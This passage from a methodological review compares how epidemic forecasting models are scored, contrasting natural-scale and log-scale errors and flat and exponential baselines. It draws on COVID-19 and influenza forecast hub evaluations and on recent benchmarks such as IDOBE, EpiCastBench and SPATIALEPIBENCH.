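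Bracher and colleagues repeated the study with fifteen models between January and April 2021. Restrictions changed little in those months, and cases rose or fell for long stretches. Most models beat the flat baseline, which had been hard to beat on cases in the autumn. The change reflects the period at least as much as the models, because a flat baseline does well when cases plateau.

The extrapolation baseline became the hardest to beat for cases. On German cases two weeks ahead, its WIS was 14,679, against 17,330 for the flat rule and 12,734 for the median ensemble. Five of the ten models with a score for that target beat the flat rule, and three beat the extrapolation.

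For deaths the ranking was different again. The ensemble's WIS two weeks ahead was 225 in Germany and 137 in Poland, less than half the extrapolation's 490 and 284. The extrapolation scored about the same as the flat rule, although German deaths were falling for almost the whole period. Extrapolation therefore does not forecast deaths well in general, even though it did in the autumn. Bracher and colleagues attribute the better death forecasts to cases and hospital admissions, which change before deaths do. Case forecasts have no comparable early signal and mostly extend the trend.

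Turning points were again the hardest to predict. In late February German cases began to rise because the more transmissible Alpha variant was replacing the original virus. Nearly all models kept predicting a decline until the rise appeared in the counts. One model had predicted an upturn on 15 February, but it had also wrongly predicted upturns earlier in the decline. Another model's forecast went from the most optimistic in the group to the most pessimistic when its team added the variant on 1 March.

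Two Polish teams did better when their country's wave peaked around Easter. Both used models that simulate individual people, and both had expected the restrictions of 27 March and drew on experience with earlier ones. Their forecasts turned downwards while most models predicted further growth. One team's average two-week error on Polish cases over the whole period was 15,022, compared with 23,027 for the ensemble and 29,638 for the extrapolation. This is the clearest case in either study of a model with more structure beating extrapolation at a turning point, where extrapolation usually fails, though the evidence comes largely from one peak.

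Over both periods together, the ensemble's case forecasts did not beat the flat rule three and four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. The US Forecast Hub had similar trouble and temporarily stopped publishing combined case forecasts more than one week ahead.

Bracher and colleagues would like a complex model to beat every simple baseline, but they point out that there are many ways to build a baseline, and at least one will probably turn out to match what happened. A critic who picks that baseline afterwards sets a test no forecaster could have prepared for, while a modeller can pick the worst baseline and make the test one that almost anyone can pass. Bracher and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a small set of baselines in advance, which the autumn study had done for only one of its three.

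## The European COVID-19 forecasts: the same errors scored on two scales

The study of Germany and Poland measured every error in cases or deaths. If forecasters compare the logarithms of the counts instead, an exponential baseline that scored much worse than a flat one can score better. Bosse and colleagues explained why, then scored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on both the natural scale, which uses the counts as they are, and the log scale.

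### Too high costs more than too low

Suppose today's count is y₀ and the actual growth rate averages r̄ over the next t days, so the count becomes y₀·exp(r̄t). One forecaster assumes a rate that is too high by ε, and another assumes one that is too low by ε. Their absolute errors are

too high: y₀·exp(r̄t)·[exp(εt) − 1]

too low: y₀·exp(r̄t)·[1 − exp(−εt)]

The last bracket equals exp(−εt)·[exp(εt) − 1], so dividing the low forecaster's error by the high forecaster's leaves

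ratio = exp(−εt)

The ratio is always below 1 and doesn't depend on the size of the place or on how fast the epidemic is really growing.

Take 1,000 cases a day, no actual growth, and an error of 0.07 per day in either direction:

| Days ahead | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the high forecast, cases | 632 | 1,664 | 3,349 | 6,099 |
| Error of the low forecast, cases | 387 | 625 | 770 | 859 |
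| Error of either forecast, log scale | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 1.96 |

The low forecast can miss by at most 1,000, while the high forecast can miss by any amount. On the log scale, both forecasts miss by εt, which is 1.47 after 21 days.

Taking logarithms keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the median minimises the expected absolute error on both scales. This asymmetry therefore does not reward a forecaster for deliberately forecasting low. But when two imperfect models are compared, the natural scale favours the one that tends to predict too low.

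To see the effect on an exponential baseline, suppose weekly cases in a symmetric wave run 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 800, 400. For a forecast two weeks ahead, the flat rule repeats the last count, and the exponential rule multiplies it twice by the last week's growth factor.

| Last count | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count two weeks later | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | |
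| Flat, error in cases | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 660 |
| Exponential, error in cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 1,680 |
| Flat, log error | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| Exponential, log error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.83 |

Measured in cases, the exponential rule's error is 2.5 times the flat rule's, but on the log scale it is 25% smaller. The exponential rule is exactly right three times during the rise, when counts are small, and badly wrong twice around the peak, when they are large.

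### What an error of 1.47 means

A log error measures relative error. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of their ratio, so a forecast of twice the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome both score 0.69. For small misses, the log error is close to the ordinary percentage error, and a forecast 5% too high scores 0.049. For larger misses, it stays closer to the symmetric percentage error, which divides the miss by the average of forecast and outcome. A forecast of three times the outcome has a log error of 1.10 and a symmetric percentage error of 1.00. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, which evaluates COVID-19 projections for England, relies on this interpretation of log error as relative error.

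A log error is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the horizon, so dividing 1.47 by 21 days gives each forecaster's error of 0.07 per day. The log error is also the exponent in the overshoot formula. On the log scale, errors still grow with the horizon, but linearly instead of exponentially.

The log scale can also give large and small places roughly equal influence on an average score, depending on how the scatter of the counts grows with their size.

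### From the variance to the transformation

Even a perfect forecast, one that matches the true distribution of outcomes, has an expected CRPS above zero. If that distribution is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected score is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Places with more scatter therefore get worse scores even when the forecasts are perfect, and scatter usually grows with the count.

To remove this effect, we need a function g for which g(C) has the same scatter at every expected count μ. A small deviation d in the count changes g by about g′(μ)·d, where g′ is the slope of g, so the standard deviation of g(C) is about g′(μ)·σ. This is constant if g′(μ) is proportional to 1/σ. Under the Poisson assumption σ = √μ, and integrating 1/√μ gives 2√μ, so the right function is the square root. If the variance is c·μ², σ is proportional to μ, and integrating 1/μ gives the logarithm. Statisticians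 call these variance-stabilising transformations.

The approximation gives these expected scores for a perfect forecaster:

| | Poisson, μ = 100 | Poisson, μ = 10,000 | Overdispersed, μ = 100 | Overdispersed, μ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scale | 5.6 | 56 | 18.7 | 1,785 |
| Square root | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 8.9 |
| Logarithm | 0.056 | 0.0056 | 0.187 | 0.179 |

The overdispersed counts have a variance of μ + μ²/10, which is nearly proportional to μ² when μ is large. The logarithm works well for these counts but overcorrects for Poisson counts, where the smaller place's score is ten times the larger one's.

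To choose between the square root and the logarithm for COVID-19, Bosse and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the WIS on the logarithm of the median forecast. A slope of 0.5 would suit the square root and a slope of 1 the logarithm. For cases and deaths at four horizons, the slopes were between 0.83 and 0.89, so the variance grew roughly as the mean to the power of 1.7 or 1.8. The logarithm therefore fits better than the square root, though it gives slightly more weight to small places.

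In the regressions for two-week case forecasts, the typical score on the natural scale rises about 3,200-fold as the median forecast increases from 10 to 100,000 cases. After a square-root transformation, it rises more than tenfold. On the log scale, it falls by about half.

### Seven models, scored twice

The Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 European countries, one to four weeks ahead. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, the Hub's own evaluation, counted 48 models. Bosse and colleagues used forecasts submitted between 8 March 2021 and 5 December 2022, and kept the seven models that had forecast both cases and deaths for every country at all four horizons on at least 46 dates. They added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. Because models had missed different weeks, they scored each pair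 on the forecasts both had made and averaged the score ratios.

For a single forecast target, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. The rankings differed considerably once Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over dates and countries, and more so at longer horizons, because each scale weights weeks and countries differently.

The Hub's ensemble came first on both scales. For cases, the largest changes between scales were for the ILM-EKF model and the Hub's flat baseline. ILM-EKF did relatively better on the log scale, which penalized its overshoots less. The flat baseline did relatively worse because its intervals often reached down to zero. An interval from 0 to 60 cases is as wide as one from 20 to 80, but after adding 1 and taking logarithms it is three times as wide.

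On the natural scale, a large part of the total score for the ensemble's two-week forecasts for Germany came from peaks, when the ensemble predicted further growth while cases were already falling. On the log scale, these misses counted for less, and the missed start of the rise in July 2021 counted for more. Across the whole data set, the natural scale penalised a missed peak much more than a missed upswing. Penalties on the log scale were more equal, though slightly higher for forecasts that were too low.

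None of the seven models is a plain exponential trend, so the evidence on such a baseline is indirect. ILM-EKF's gain is in the expected direction. But Bosse and colleagues had also removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, that had too much influence on the averages. They wanted to show how the scales differ under normal conditions, and say that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. A plain exponential baseline would probably have produced more of these forecasts than any of the seven models.

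### A damped growth model at the same Hub

Abbott, Sherratt and colleagues tested something closer to an exponential baseline in *Evaluating an epidemiologically motivated surrogate model of a multi-model ensemble*. Their model carries the latest weekly growth rate forward, lets it vary at random, and shrinks it towards zero. They wanted it to imitate the Hub's ensemble with little computation, and submitted its case forecasts to the Hub from January to July 2022.

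On logarithmic plots, the model's forecasts looked much like the ensemble's. On ordinary plots, they showed peaks far above anything that happened. Abbott and colleagues scored them on the natural scale, in cases per 10,000 people:

| Model's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the mean scores | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Median ratio | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

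The gap between the rows at four weeks comes from a minority of very bad forecasts, which are penalized most heavily on the natural scale. Abbott and colleagues suspect that the model did poorly largely because of the choice of score. They point out that its stated uncertainty was more accurate, since its 90% intervals contained 92% of outcomes and the ensemble's contained 79%.

The scoring scale probably explains only part of the gap. The model beat the ensemble on 31% of individual forecasts, and the two scales usually agree on which of two forecasts is better. The ensemble would probably still have scored better on the log scale, though by a smaller margin. Abbott and colleagues did not calculate scores on the log scale, which would have settled the question.

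### A thousandfold overshoot scores 6.9

The log scale can also hide a failed forecast, because log error grows slowly as an overshoot gets larger. A forecast of 1,000 times the observed count has a log error of 6.9, only about ten times the error of a forecast of twice the observed count. If 1,000 cases occur, the first forecast is too high by 999,000 cases and the second by 1,000.

Averaging makes such a failure even harder to see. The exponential trend for the invented US county predicted 361 million cases a week ahead. If the total stayed at 10, the log error, after adding 1 to both numbers, would be 17.3. Averaged over 3,104 counties, that error adds 0.0056 to the mean, as much as forecasting double the actual count in 25 counties.

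The log average therefore makes the method look safe, but a single county like this can determine the RMSE. A person would notice a forecast of 361 million and discard it, but an automated system might pass it on to the people who order supplies.

### Hospitals need beds, not logarithms

Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale in their paper on the WIS. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should get a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. On the log scale, the two errors get almost the same penalty.

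A formal argument also supports scoring forecasts in beds or cases. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) consider a planner who buys a resource at a cost C per unit and loses L for every unit of unmet need. One more unit is worth buying as long as the probability of needing it exceeds C/L. If a bed costs 1 and a missing bed costs 5, the planner buys enough beds to meet the need with a probability of 80%. Each idle bed then wastes 1, and each missing bed costs 4 more than buying it would have. Averaging such losses over planners with different costs gives the CRPS. The CRPS and the WIS can therefore be interpreted in units of the resource, but this interpretation is lost on the log scale.

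The natural scale does not suit every planner either. Suppose a planner needs 1,000 beds, and an idle bed costs 1 while a missing bed costs 4. Two forecasters misjudge the daily growth rate by 0.07, one too high and one too low, and the planner buys exactly the number of beds that one of them predicts for day 21. The high forecast costs 3,349 in idle beds. The low forecast leaves 770 beds missing, which costs 3,080. These costs are nearly equal, and the two errors are equal on the log scale, although the absolute errors differ by a factor of more than four. If a missing bed cost less than 4, the high forecast would be more expensive by a wider margin.

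If a planner only has to divide a fixed supply among regions, an overshoot may not matter. When the forecasts for all regions have distributions of the same shape, multiplying every forecast by the same factor leaves the best division unchanged, so an exponential baseline that is ten times too high everywhere would be as useful for this purpose as a perfect one.

Gerding and colleagues tested this kind of decision on forecasts of US hospital admissions for 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave. They supposed 15,000 units of a resource had to be divided among the states and counted the unmet need that a better division would have avoided. Of the ten models, the one with the second-best WIS (102) left 1,358 units of avoidable unmet need, while one with a WIS of 133 left 669. Over 13 weeks, no individual model beat dividing the resource by population, though the Forecast Hub's ensemble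 did. A good WIS therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision, even when both are scored in the same units.

### Zeros and the added constant

Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators add a constant a to every forecast and outcome first. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* describes adding 1, as Bosse and colleagues did. The constant hardly matters for counts above about 50 times its size, but it can decide the result for small ones:

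| Log error with added constant of | 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0, recorded 3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.00003 |
| Forecast 3,000, recorded 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.020 |

With a constant of 0.001, missing three cases produces a larger error than a thousandfold overshoot in a large country. With a constant of 100,000, the overshoot produces an error about 650 times as large as missing three cases, almost the same ratio as in cases. A very large constant therefore makes the scores behave much as they do on the natural scale. In the European data, Bosse and colleagues found that the smallest countries had the most weight with a constant of 0.001, while large countries dominated again with a constant ten times the median count.

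An evaluator could therefore pick a constant that favours a particular model. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the constant before they see the forecasts, as Bracher and colleagues recommend for baselines. Evaluators who take the logarithm of the finished score, instead of scoring the logged counts, reward forecasters for understating their uncertainty. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster who knew that the true standard deviation was 1 got the best expected score by reporting 0.9.

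### Small counts look badly forecast even by a perfect model

Some error is unavoidable on any scale. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, argue that forecasters should ask what error they could ideally achieve before judging the one they have. They work for Blue Yonder, a company that sells retail forecasts and has applied for patents on the method. If a shop sells a product to many customers who each buy it rarely and independently, sales are close to Poisson. Even a forecaster who knows the exact expected count then has these average errors:

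| Expected count | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss | 0.74 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 80 |
| Average miss ÷ expected count | 74% | 25% | 8% | 0.8% |

So a 70% error is excellent for a product that sells once a day, while a 20% error is disappointing for one that sells 100 times a day.

Tichy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with sales data from M5, a retail forecasting competition. For each recorded sale they generated an expected count that could have produced it, which made the artificial forecasts equally good in every department. The average error was 0.90 items in a food department and 0.24 in a hobby department, so the food forecasts looked worse. As a share of sales, the errors were 37% and 77%, so the hobby forecasts looked worse. Both differences arose only because food products sold faster.

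They recommend grouping forecasts by predicted count and comparing each group's error with the lowest achievable error. Grouping by outcome would be misleading, because the highest outcomes include some that were high by chance, and even a perfect forecast looks too low for those.

The Poisson floor is usually too low for epidemics, because infections are not independent. On a day with 1,500 expected US deaths, a perfect forecast would miss by about 2% under the Poisson assumption but by roughly 20% with the scatter that Kim and colleagues estimated. A model with an average error of 25% would therefore be close to the best achievable accuracy under their estimate, but far from it under the Poisson assumption.

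For small places, however, the Poisson floor is high on the log scale. Poisson variation alone gives a logged count a standard deviation of about 0.2 when 25 cases are expected and 0.02 when 2,500 are. An average log score over many small counties therefore partly measures how small they are. Comparing two models on the same counties removes most of this problem, because the floor is the same for both.

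### Which question each scale answers

Scores on the natural scale measure how many cases, beds or tests a forecast was wrong by, so they suit a national planner who orders supplies for the places and weeks with the most patients. Log-scale scores measure how well a model predicted growth in a typical place and week, which suits a health department that wants to know early that a wave has begun.

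In the symmetric wave, a planner who ordered supplies using the exponential rule would have had 6,000 too many at the last forecast, so it makes sense for the natural-scale score to penalize that error heavily. The same rule would have served a department watching for the start of the wave better than the flat rule, because it forecast the rise correctly three times while the flat rule predicted no growth. Bosse and colleagues suggest that users who care about both oversupply and early warning can combine the two scores, with weights they choose.

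## Ten baselines compared on COVID-19 and influenza forecasts

The choice of baseline can affect how a model is judged as much as the choice of scoring scale does. In *Mind the Baseline* (2025), Stapper and Funk ran ten baselines on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs and compared the hubs' models with each of them. Only 10% of the influenza models beat one of the baselines, while 93% beat another.

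### Which baselines follow a trend

Stapper and Funk, in *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, document a software package with ten baselines, presumably the same ten.

| Baseline | What it forecasts | Does it extend a trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The last value | No |
| Marginal | The average of recent or of all past values | No |
| Kernel density | A smoothed version of the distribution of past values | No |
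| Last similar dates | Values from the same point in earlier seasons | Only with an optional correction |
| Increase-decrease-stable | Looks for a trend in the last few values | When it detects one |
| Polynomial trend | A least-squares line or curve | Yes |
| ARMA | A weighted sum of past values and past forecast errors | Only with an optional drift |
| INARCH | A count whose mean depends on the latest counts | Depends on the fitted coefficients |
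| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | A running level, with optional trend and season | Only if the forecaster adds one |
| STL | Splits the series into season, trend and remainder | Depends on how the forecaster continues the trend part |

A baseline's name often isn't enough to tell what it predicts. ETS in this package has no trend unless the forecaster adds one, so it behaves much like a flat baseline. With a multiplicative trend, it becomes the exponential smoothing model from the German and Polish study. The polynomial baseline is a straight line by default, but the package can take logarithms first, which turns the line into an exponential curve.

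INARCH, a model for count data, is the least obvious case. In its simplest form the expected count is ω + α·(last count). If α is below 1, the forecast drifts back towards ω/(1 − α), and if α is above 1, it grows exponentially. Take the invented city whose nine daily counts rise from 20 to 50. Regressing each count on the one before by least squares gives α = 1.10 and ω = 0.6, which means growth of about 10% a day. A rule that seems to be about persistence turns into an exponential baseline as soon as the counts rise steadily. (Many programs prevent this by keeping α below 1.)

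### One model, five baselines

Relative skill, like the relative WIS, is a model's error or score divided by the baseline's on the same forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose a structured model forecasts cases in the invented city, where growth slows to zero over three weeks and the count is 95 after one week and 161 after four. The model misses by 20 cases one week ahead and by 60 four weeks ahead.

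| Baseline | Forecast, 7 days | Model's relative error | Forecast, 28 days | Model's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine days | 33 | 0.32 | 33 | 0.47 |
| Constant | 50 | 0.44 | 50 | 0.54 |
| Linear trend | 73 | 0.91 | 149 | 5.0 |
| Regression on the previous day | 104 | 2.2 | 836 | 0.09 |
| Exponential trend | 108 | 1.5 | 1,146 | 0.06 |

The model's error is the same in every row. One week ahead, its developers could report that it cut the error by 68% or more than doubled it, depending on the baseline. Four weeks ahead, the exponential trend has become the easiest of the five baselines to beat, and the linear trend, whose forecast is close only by luck, is the hardest.

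The share of models that beat a baseline can change much more than the baseline's own score. Suppose 30 models have WIS values from 71 to 100 in steps of 1. Three of them (10%) beat a baseline that scores 73.5, and 28 (93%) beat one that scores 98.5. The second baseline's score is 34% worse, but 25 of the models score between the two. Such bunching is plausible because hub models often use the same data and similar methods. When it happens, the share of models that beat the baseline is a poor measure of how large their advantage was.

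Stapper and Funk found that some baselines also changed the order of the models considerably. This looks impossible at first, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order alone. It can happen if the evaluator computes a ratio for each place or week and then averages the ratios:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Average ratio to baseline P | Average ratio to baseline Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
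| Model A's error | 10 | 40 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Model B's error | 20 | 30 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Baseline P's error | 20 | 40 | | |
| Baseline Q's error | 40 | 20 | | |

Model A scores better than model B when P is the baseline, and B scores better when Q is, although the two models have the same total error. The region that the baseline forecast well gets more weight. Using the geometric mean of the ratios would remove this effect, because the baseline then cancels when two models are compared.

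Missing forecasts also complicate the comparison. Suppose half the weeks are quiet and half are busy. The baseline has a WIS of 20 in quiet weeks and 100 in busy ones, while model B has 16 and 90. Model A forecasts only the quiet weeks and has a WIS of 18. Dividing each model's average WIS by the baseline's average over all weeks gives A a relative score of 18/60 = 0.30 and B one of 53/60 = 0.88, even though B was better in every week that both forecast.

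The US Forecast Hub's evaluators therefore compare models in pairs, as Bosse and colleagues did with the European forecasts. They take the geometric mean of each model's score ratios against all models, itself included, and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean. Here A's ratios are 1, 18/16 and 18/20, with a geometric mean of 1.00. The means for B and the baseline are 0.92 and 1.08, so the relative scores are 0.93 for A and 0.85 for B, which correctly ranks B ahead of A. But no adjustment can show how A would have done in a busy week.

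The EPIFORGE guidelines, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, advise forecasters to use a published model as the comparator if it clearly improves on simpler ones for the same target. They note that there may be no such model for a new disease.

### A well-calibrated baseline can be a poor forecaster

*Mind the Baseline* sets out criteria for a suitable baseline, and none of the ten met all of them. One conflict is between calibration and accuracy, because baselines whose intervals contained outcomes as often as they should did not necessarily forecast well.

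Suppose a weekly count varies around a long-run average of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300, and typically changes by about 100 from one week to the next. One baseline always forecasts the long-run distribution. Its 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes, and its expected CRPS is 169. Another baseline repeats the last count but assumes a typical weekly change of only 50. Its 95% intervals contain only 67% of outcomes, but its expected CRPS is better, at 61.

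A model can beat the first baseline just by starting from last week's count, and the second just by using wider intervals, so beating either is weak evidence that the model can predict growth.

The CDC's hubs use a flat baseline, and *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, gives the formula. The forecast is the last value plus a random change drawn from the weekly differences in the past data. Suppose the counts were 100, 130, 120, 160 and 200. The differences are +30, −10, +40 and +40, which average +25, so a random walk using only these differences would drift upwards by 25 a week, a linear trend. The hubs also include the negative of each difference, so the changes average zero and the median forecast stays at 200.

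The past differences also set the width of the intervals. Large changes from an earlier wave remain in the record, so the intervals can stay wide long after the wave has passed. Wide intervals are inefficient in a quiet period, but they were useful in the US when cases began to rise.

### Why the flat baseline was hard to beat on US cases

Lopez and colleagues used this type of baseline to judge 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 cases, submitted by teams between July 2020 and December 2021. Seven of 22 models beat it for states and 11 beat it nationally, on scores averaged over horizons of one to four weeks. According to the paper's abstract, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but these counts don't support that. Scores and coverage were worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

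Only the Hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine learning models with weights that its team chose by hand each week. It had the best record on most measures, but its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The pairwise scores allow for the missing weeks as described above, but LNQ-ens1's lead still comes from a period without two of the three waves that gave the other models the most trouble.

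The intervals were much too narrow. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at the national, state or county level. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23% for one team, and only LNQ-ens1 reached 90% for every type of place. Coverage fell below 50% while cases were rising in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In November 2020, the Hub's ensemble had this problem even one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the outcome lay outside the 95% interval for most places at every horizon.

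To see where the errors came from, Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to sort weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. The teams generally forecast too few cases in rising phases and too many in falling ones. They predicted increases most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks. Their forecasts mostly followed growth that had already happened, as an extrapolated trend does.

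A flat baseline forecasts no change, so it misses every upswing. But it scored better than most teams' models in the rising and falling phases, which Lopez and colleagues attribute entirely to its wider intervals. For example, a state might go from 1,000 cases one week to 1,600 the next. A trend model might have forecast 1,250, with a 95% interval from 1,150 to 1,350. The flat baseline would have forecast 1,000, which is further off, but its interval from 350 to 1,650 would have included the actual count.

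| | Miss of the median | Width of interval | Distance outside | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 350 | 200 | 250 | 287 |
| Flat baseline | 600 | 1,300 | 0 | 222 |

The trend model correctly predicted an increase and had the better central forecast, but it scored worse. It would have been more useful to a health department that wanted early warning, but anyone who took its interval at face value would have been badly misled about how large the increase could be.

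Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. According to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025), about two-thirds of 27 models in the US hub beat a naive baseline on deaths. Lopez and colleagues point to the early signal from case counts, which also helped in Germany and Poland. The share of models that beat a flat baseline therefore depends on the target as well as the models, so the success rate for deaths is a poor guide to the rate for cases.

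Models that follow recent growth have struggled to beat the flat baseline, particularly at peaks. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) describes a model based on splines (flexible smooth curves) that its team submitted to CDC's influenza hub in the first half of 2022. The model performed worse than the flat baseline, and it did poorly at peaks because it tended to predict too many admissions afterwards. The team had noticed the same problem with COVID-19 and developed a correction for it. The team's later models beat the flat baseline but not the hub's ensemble.

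Trend models that overshoot can also make a combined forecast worse. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* tested how much each model contributed to combined COVID-19 forecasts. An experimental growth-rate model made their interval scores up to 50% worse around December, when pressure on hospitals was approaching its peak. The model could behave oddly when growth was close to zero, as it is at a peak. It did better than average later in the season.

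### Ten seasons of influenza forecasts

Influenza forecasts have a longer record than COVID-19 forecasts. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews six seasons of forecasts of influenza-like illness (2014/15 to 2019/20) and four seasons of forecasts of hospital admissions (2021/22 to 2024/25).

Hines and colleagues scored the two periods differently. For influenza-like illness, they used the exponentiated logarithmic score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the actual outcomes, so higher is better. A model that gave the outcomes probabilities of 50% and 20% in two weeks would score 32%. For hospital admissions, they used the logarithm of the relative WIS.

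In the earlier period, statistical models generally did better than machine learning models and mechanistic models of transmission. Hines and colleagues found no consistent difference among the three types in the later period. Combined forecasts did better overall, and CDC's own ensemble was among the top performers every year.

The change between the periods is hard to interpret because the target also changed, from a share of doctor's visits, with years of past seasons to learn from, to hospital admissions, which had a short history. That could have reduced the statistical models' advantage even if no other type of model had improved. Hines and colleagues also found that teams with more years in the challenge forecast more accurately, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. The teams may have learned from experience, or the weaker ones may have dropped out.

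Simple statistical models have remained competitive for COVID-19 too. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists a classic autoregression among the best individual models in the US hub for hospital admissions. The list also includes a machine learning model and one based on the renewal equation. A good autoregression is a much harder test than a flat rule, and hub evaluations that report only skill relative to the flat rule leave out that harder test.

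### Over 10,000 outbreaks

Hub evaluations cover a few diseases and a few years. For *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, from smallpox in 1910 to influenza in 2025, and tested 11 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. They call all 11 "baselines" because future researchers can compare new models with them. Nine are neural networks, and the other two are ETS and ARIMA, a relative of ARMA that models the changes in a series, so the set doesn't include a flat rule.

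ETS and ARIMA used only data from the outbreak being forecast, starting with eight weeks. Adiga and colleagues trained the neural networks on 60% of the outbreaks, about 6,500, and tested them on outbreaks not used in training. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a percentage of the actual count. The multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network, and the temporal fusion transformer is a more complex one.

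| MAPE, % | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 56 | 69 | 83 | 100 |
| ARIMA | 67 | 95 | 130 | 166 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 65 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 50 | 59 | 66 | 73 |
| Neural networks that ETS beat, out of 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

One week ahead, ETS beat most of the neural networks and had the lowest squared error of all 11 models. Four weeks ahead, it beat only one neural network. ARIMA's 166% error must come largely from forecasts that were too high. A forecast of zero is off by exactly 100%, so a larger error requires a forecast of more than twice the actual count (or a negative one).

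ETS also did best before the peak, while the transformer did best after it. This is to be expected, since ETS continues recent growth and the networks were trained on thousands of outbreaks that ended. The way Adiga and colleagues divided the data may also have helped the networks. They used a program that finds waves in a complete series, so nearly every test series rises and then falls, a pattern the networks could learn from the training outbreaks. A forecaster working during an outbreak doesn't know whether the data will end up as one wave or whether the peak has passed.

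The same study also reports a normalised WIS, which is the WIS divided by the actual count. Its values are hard to interpret, so the percentage errors are a safer guide. ETS scores 4.1 one week ahead, which would mean a typical WIS of about four times the count, but its median forecast is off by only 56%. Very wide intervals around small counts could explain the difference. The formula printed in the paper could also explain it, because it omits a factor of α/2 from the penalty for outcomes outside an interval. Missing a 98% interval would then be penalised 100 times as heavily as under the standard WIS.

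### Repeating the last value

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, compared 15 models on 40 data sets, each with counts for several regions. Its only simple rule is the flat rule missing from *IDOBE*, also called the naive forecast. The other models range from decision trees to Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which their developers had already trained on large collections of other time series. For weekly data the horizons are 4, 8 and 12 weeks, longer than in most hubs.

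One of their measures, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides a model's average miss by the average miss of a one-step flat forecast on the training data. In the invented city, the nine counts change by 4 cases a day on average, so the divisor is 4. If a linear trend misses by 22 cases a week ahead, its MASE is 5.5, and the flat rule's miss of 45 gives a MASE of about 11. Both are far above 1, although the linear trend halved the flat rule's error. A MASE above 1 at a long horizon therefore doesn't show that a model did worse than the flat rule at that horizon. An evaluator has to compare it with the flat rule's MASE at the same horizon.

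The benchmark has no baseline that extends a trend, so a model could beat the naive forecast just by following recent growth, which a straight line also does. Panja and colleagues left out one classical method, vector autoregression, because long runs of zeros often make its estimates unstable. In their COVID-19 data for China, 75% of the regional counts are zeros. Zeros caused similar problems for the exponential trend in US counties. Panja and colleagues also ran the learned models with default settings, so tuning might improve them.

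*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tested whether data from neighbouring regions improve forecasts. It compared 11 models that combine a region's own history with that of bordering regions against three univariate baselines, which use only the region's own data, on 11 data sets of COVID-19 and influenza. Most of the spatial models did worse than repeating the last value, at horizons from one day to one month.

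This held even during outbreaks, when a rule that predicts no change should be easy to beat. Lyu and colleagues found that the models often underestimated outbreaks or missed them entirely. The models also handled zeros and outliers poorly. Adding knowledge about epidemics, such as weekday patterns in reporting or the equations of the SIR model, improved some of them, but the spatial models still did not beat the simpler univariate ones.

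The contrast with *IDOBE* may come partly from the training data. Lyu and colleagues retrained each model every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations, using 80 of them for fitting. Eighty daily observations cover less than 12 weeks, which is often too short to contain a complete wave. The networks in *IDOBE* learned from thousands of completed outbreaks. Retraining on recent data is closer to forecasting a new disease, and in that setting the flat rule is a serious competitor.

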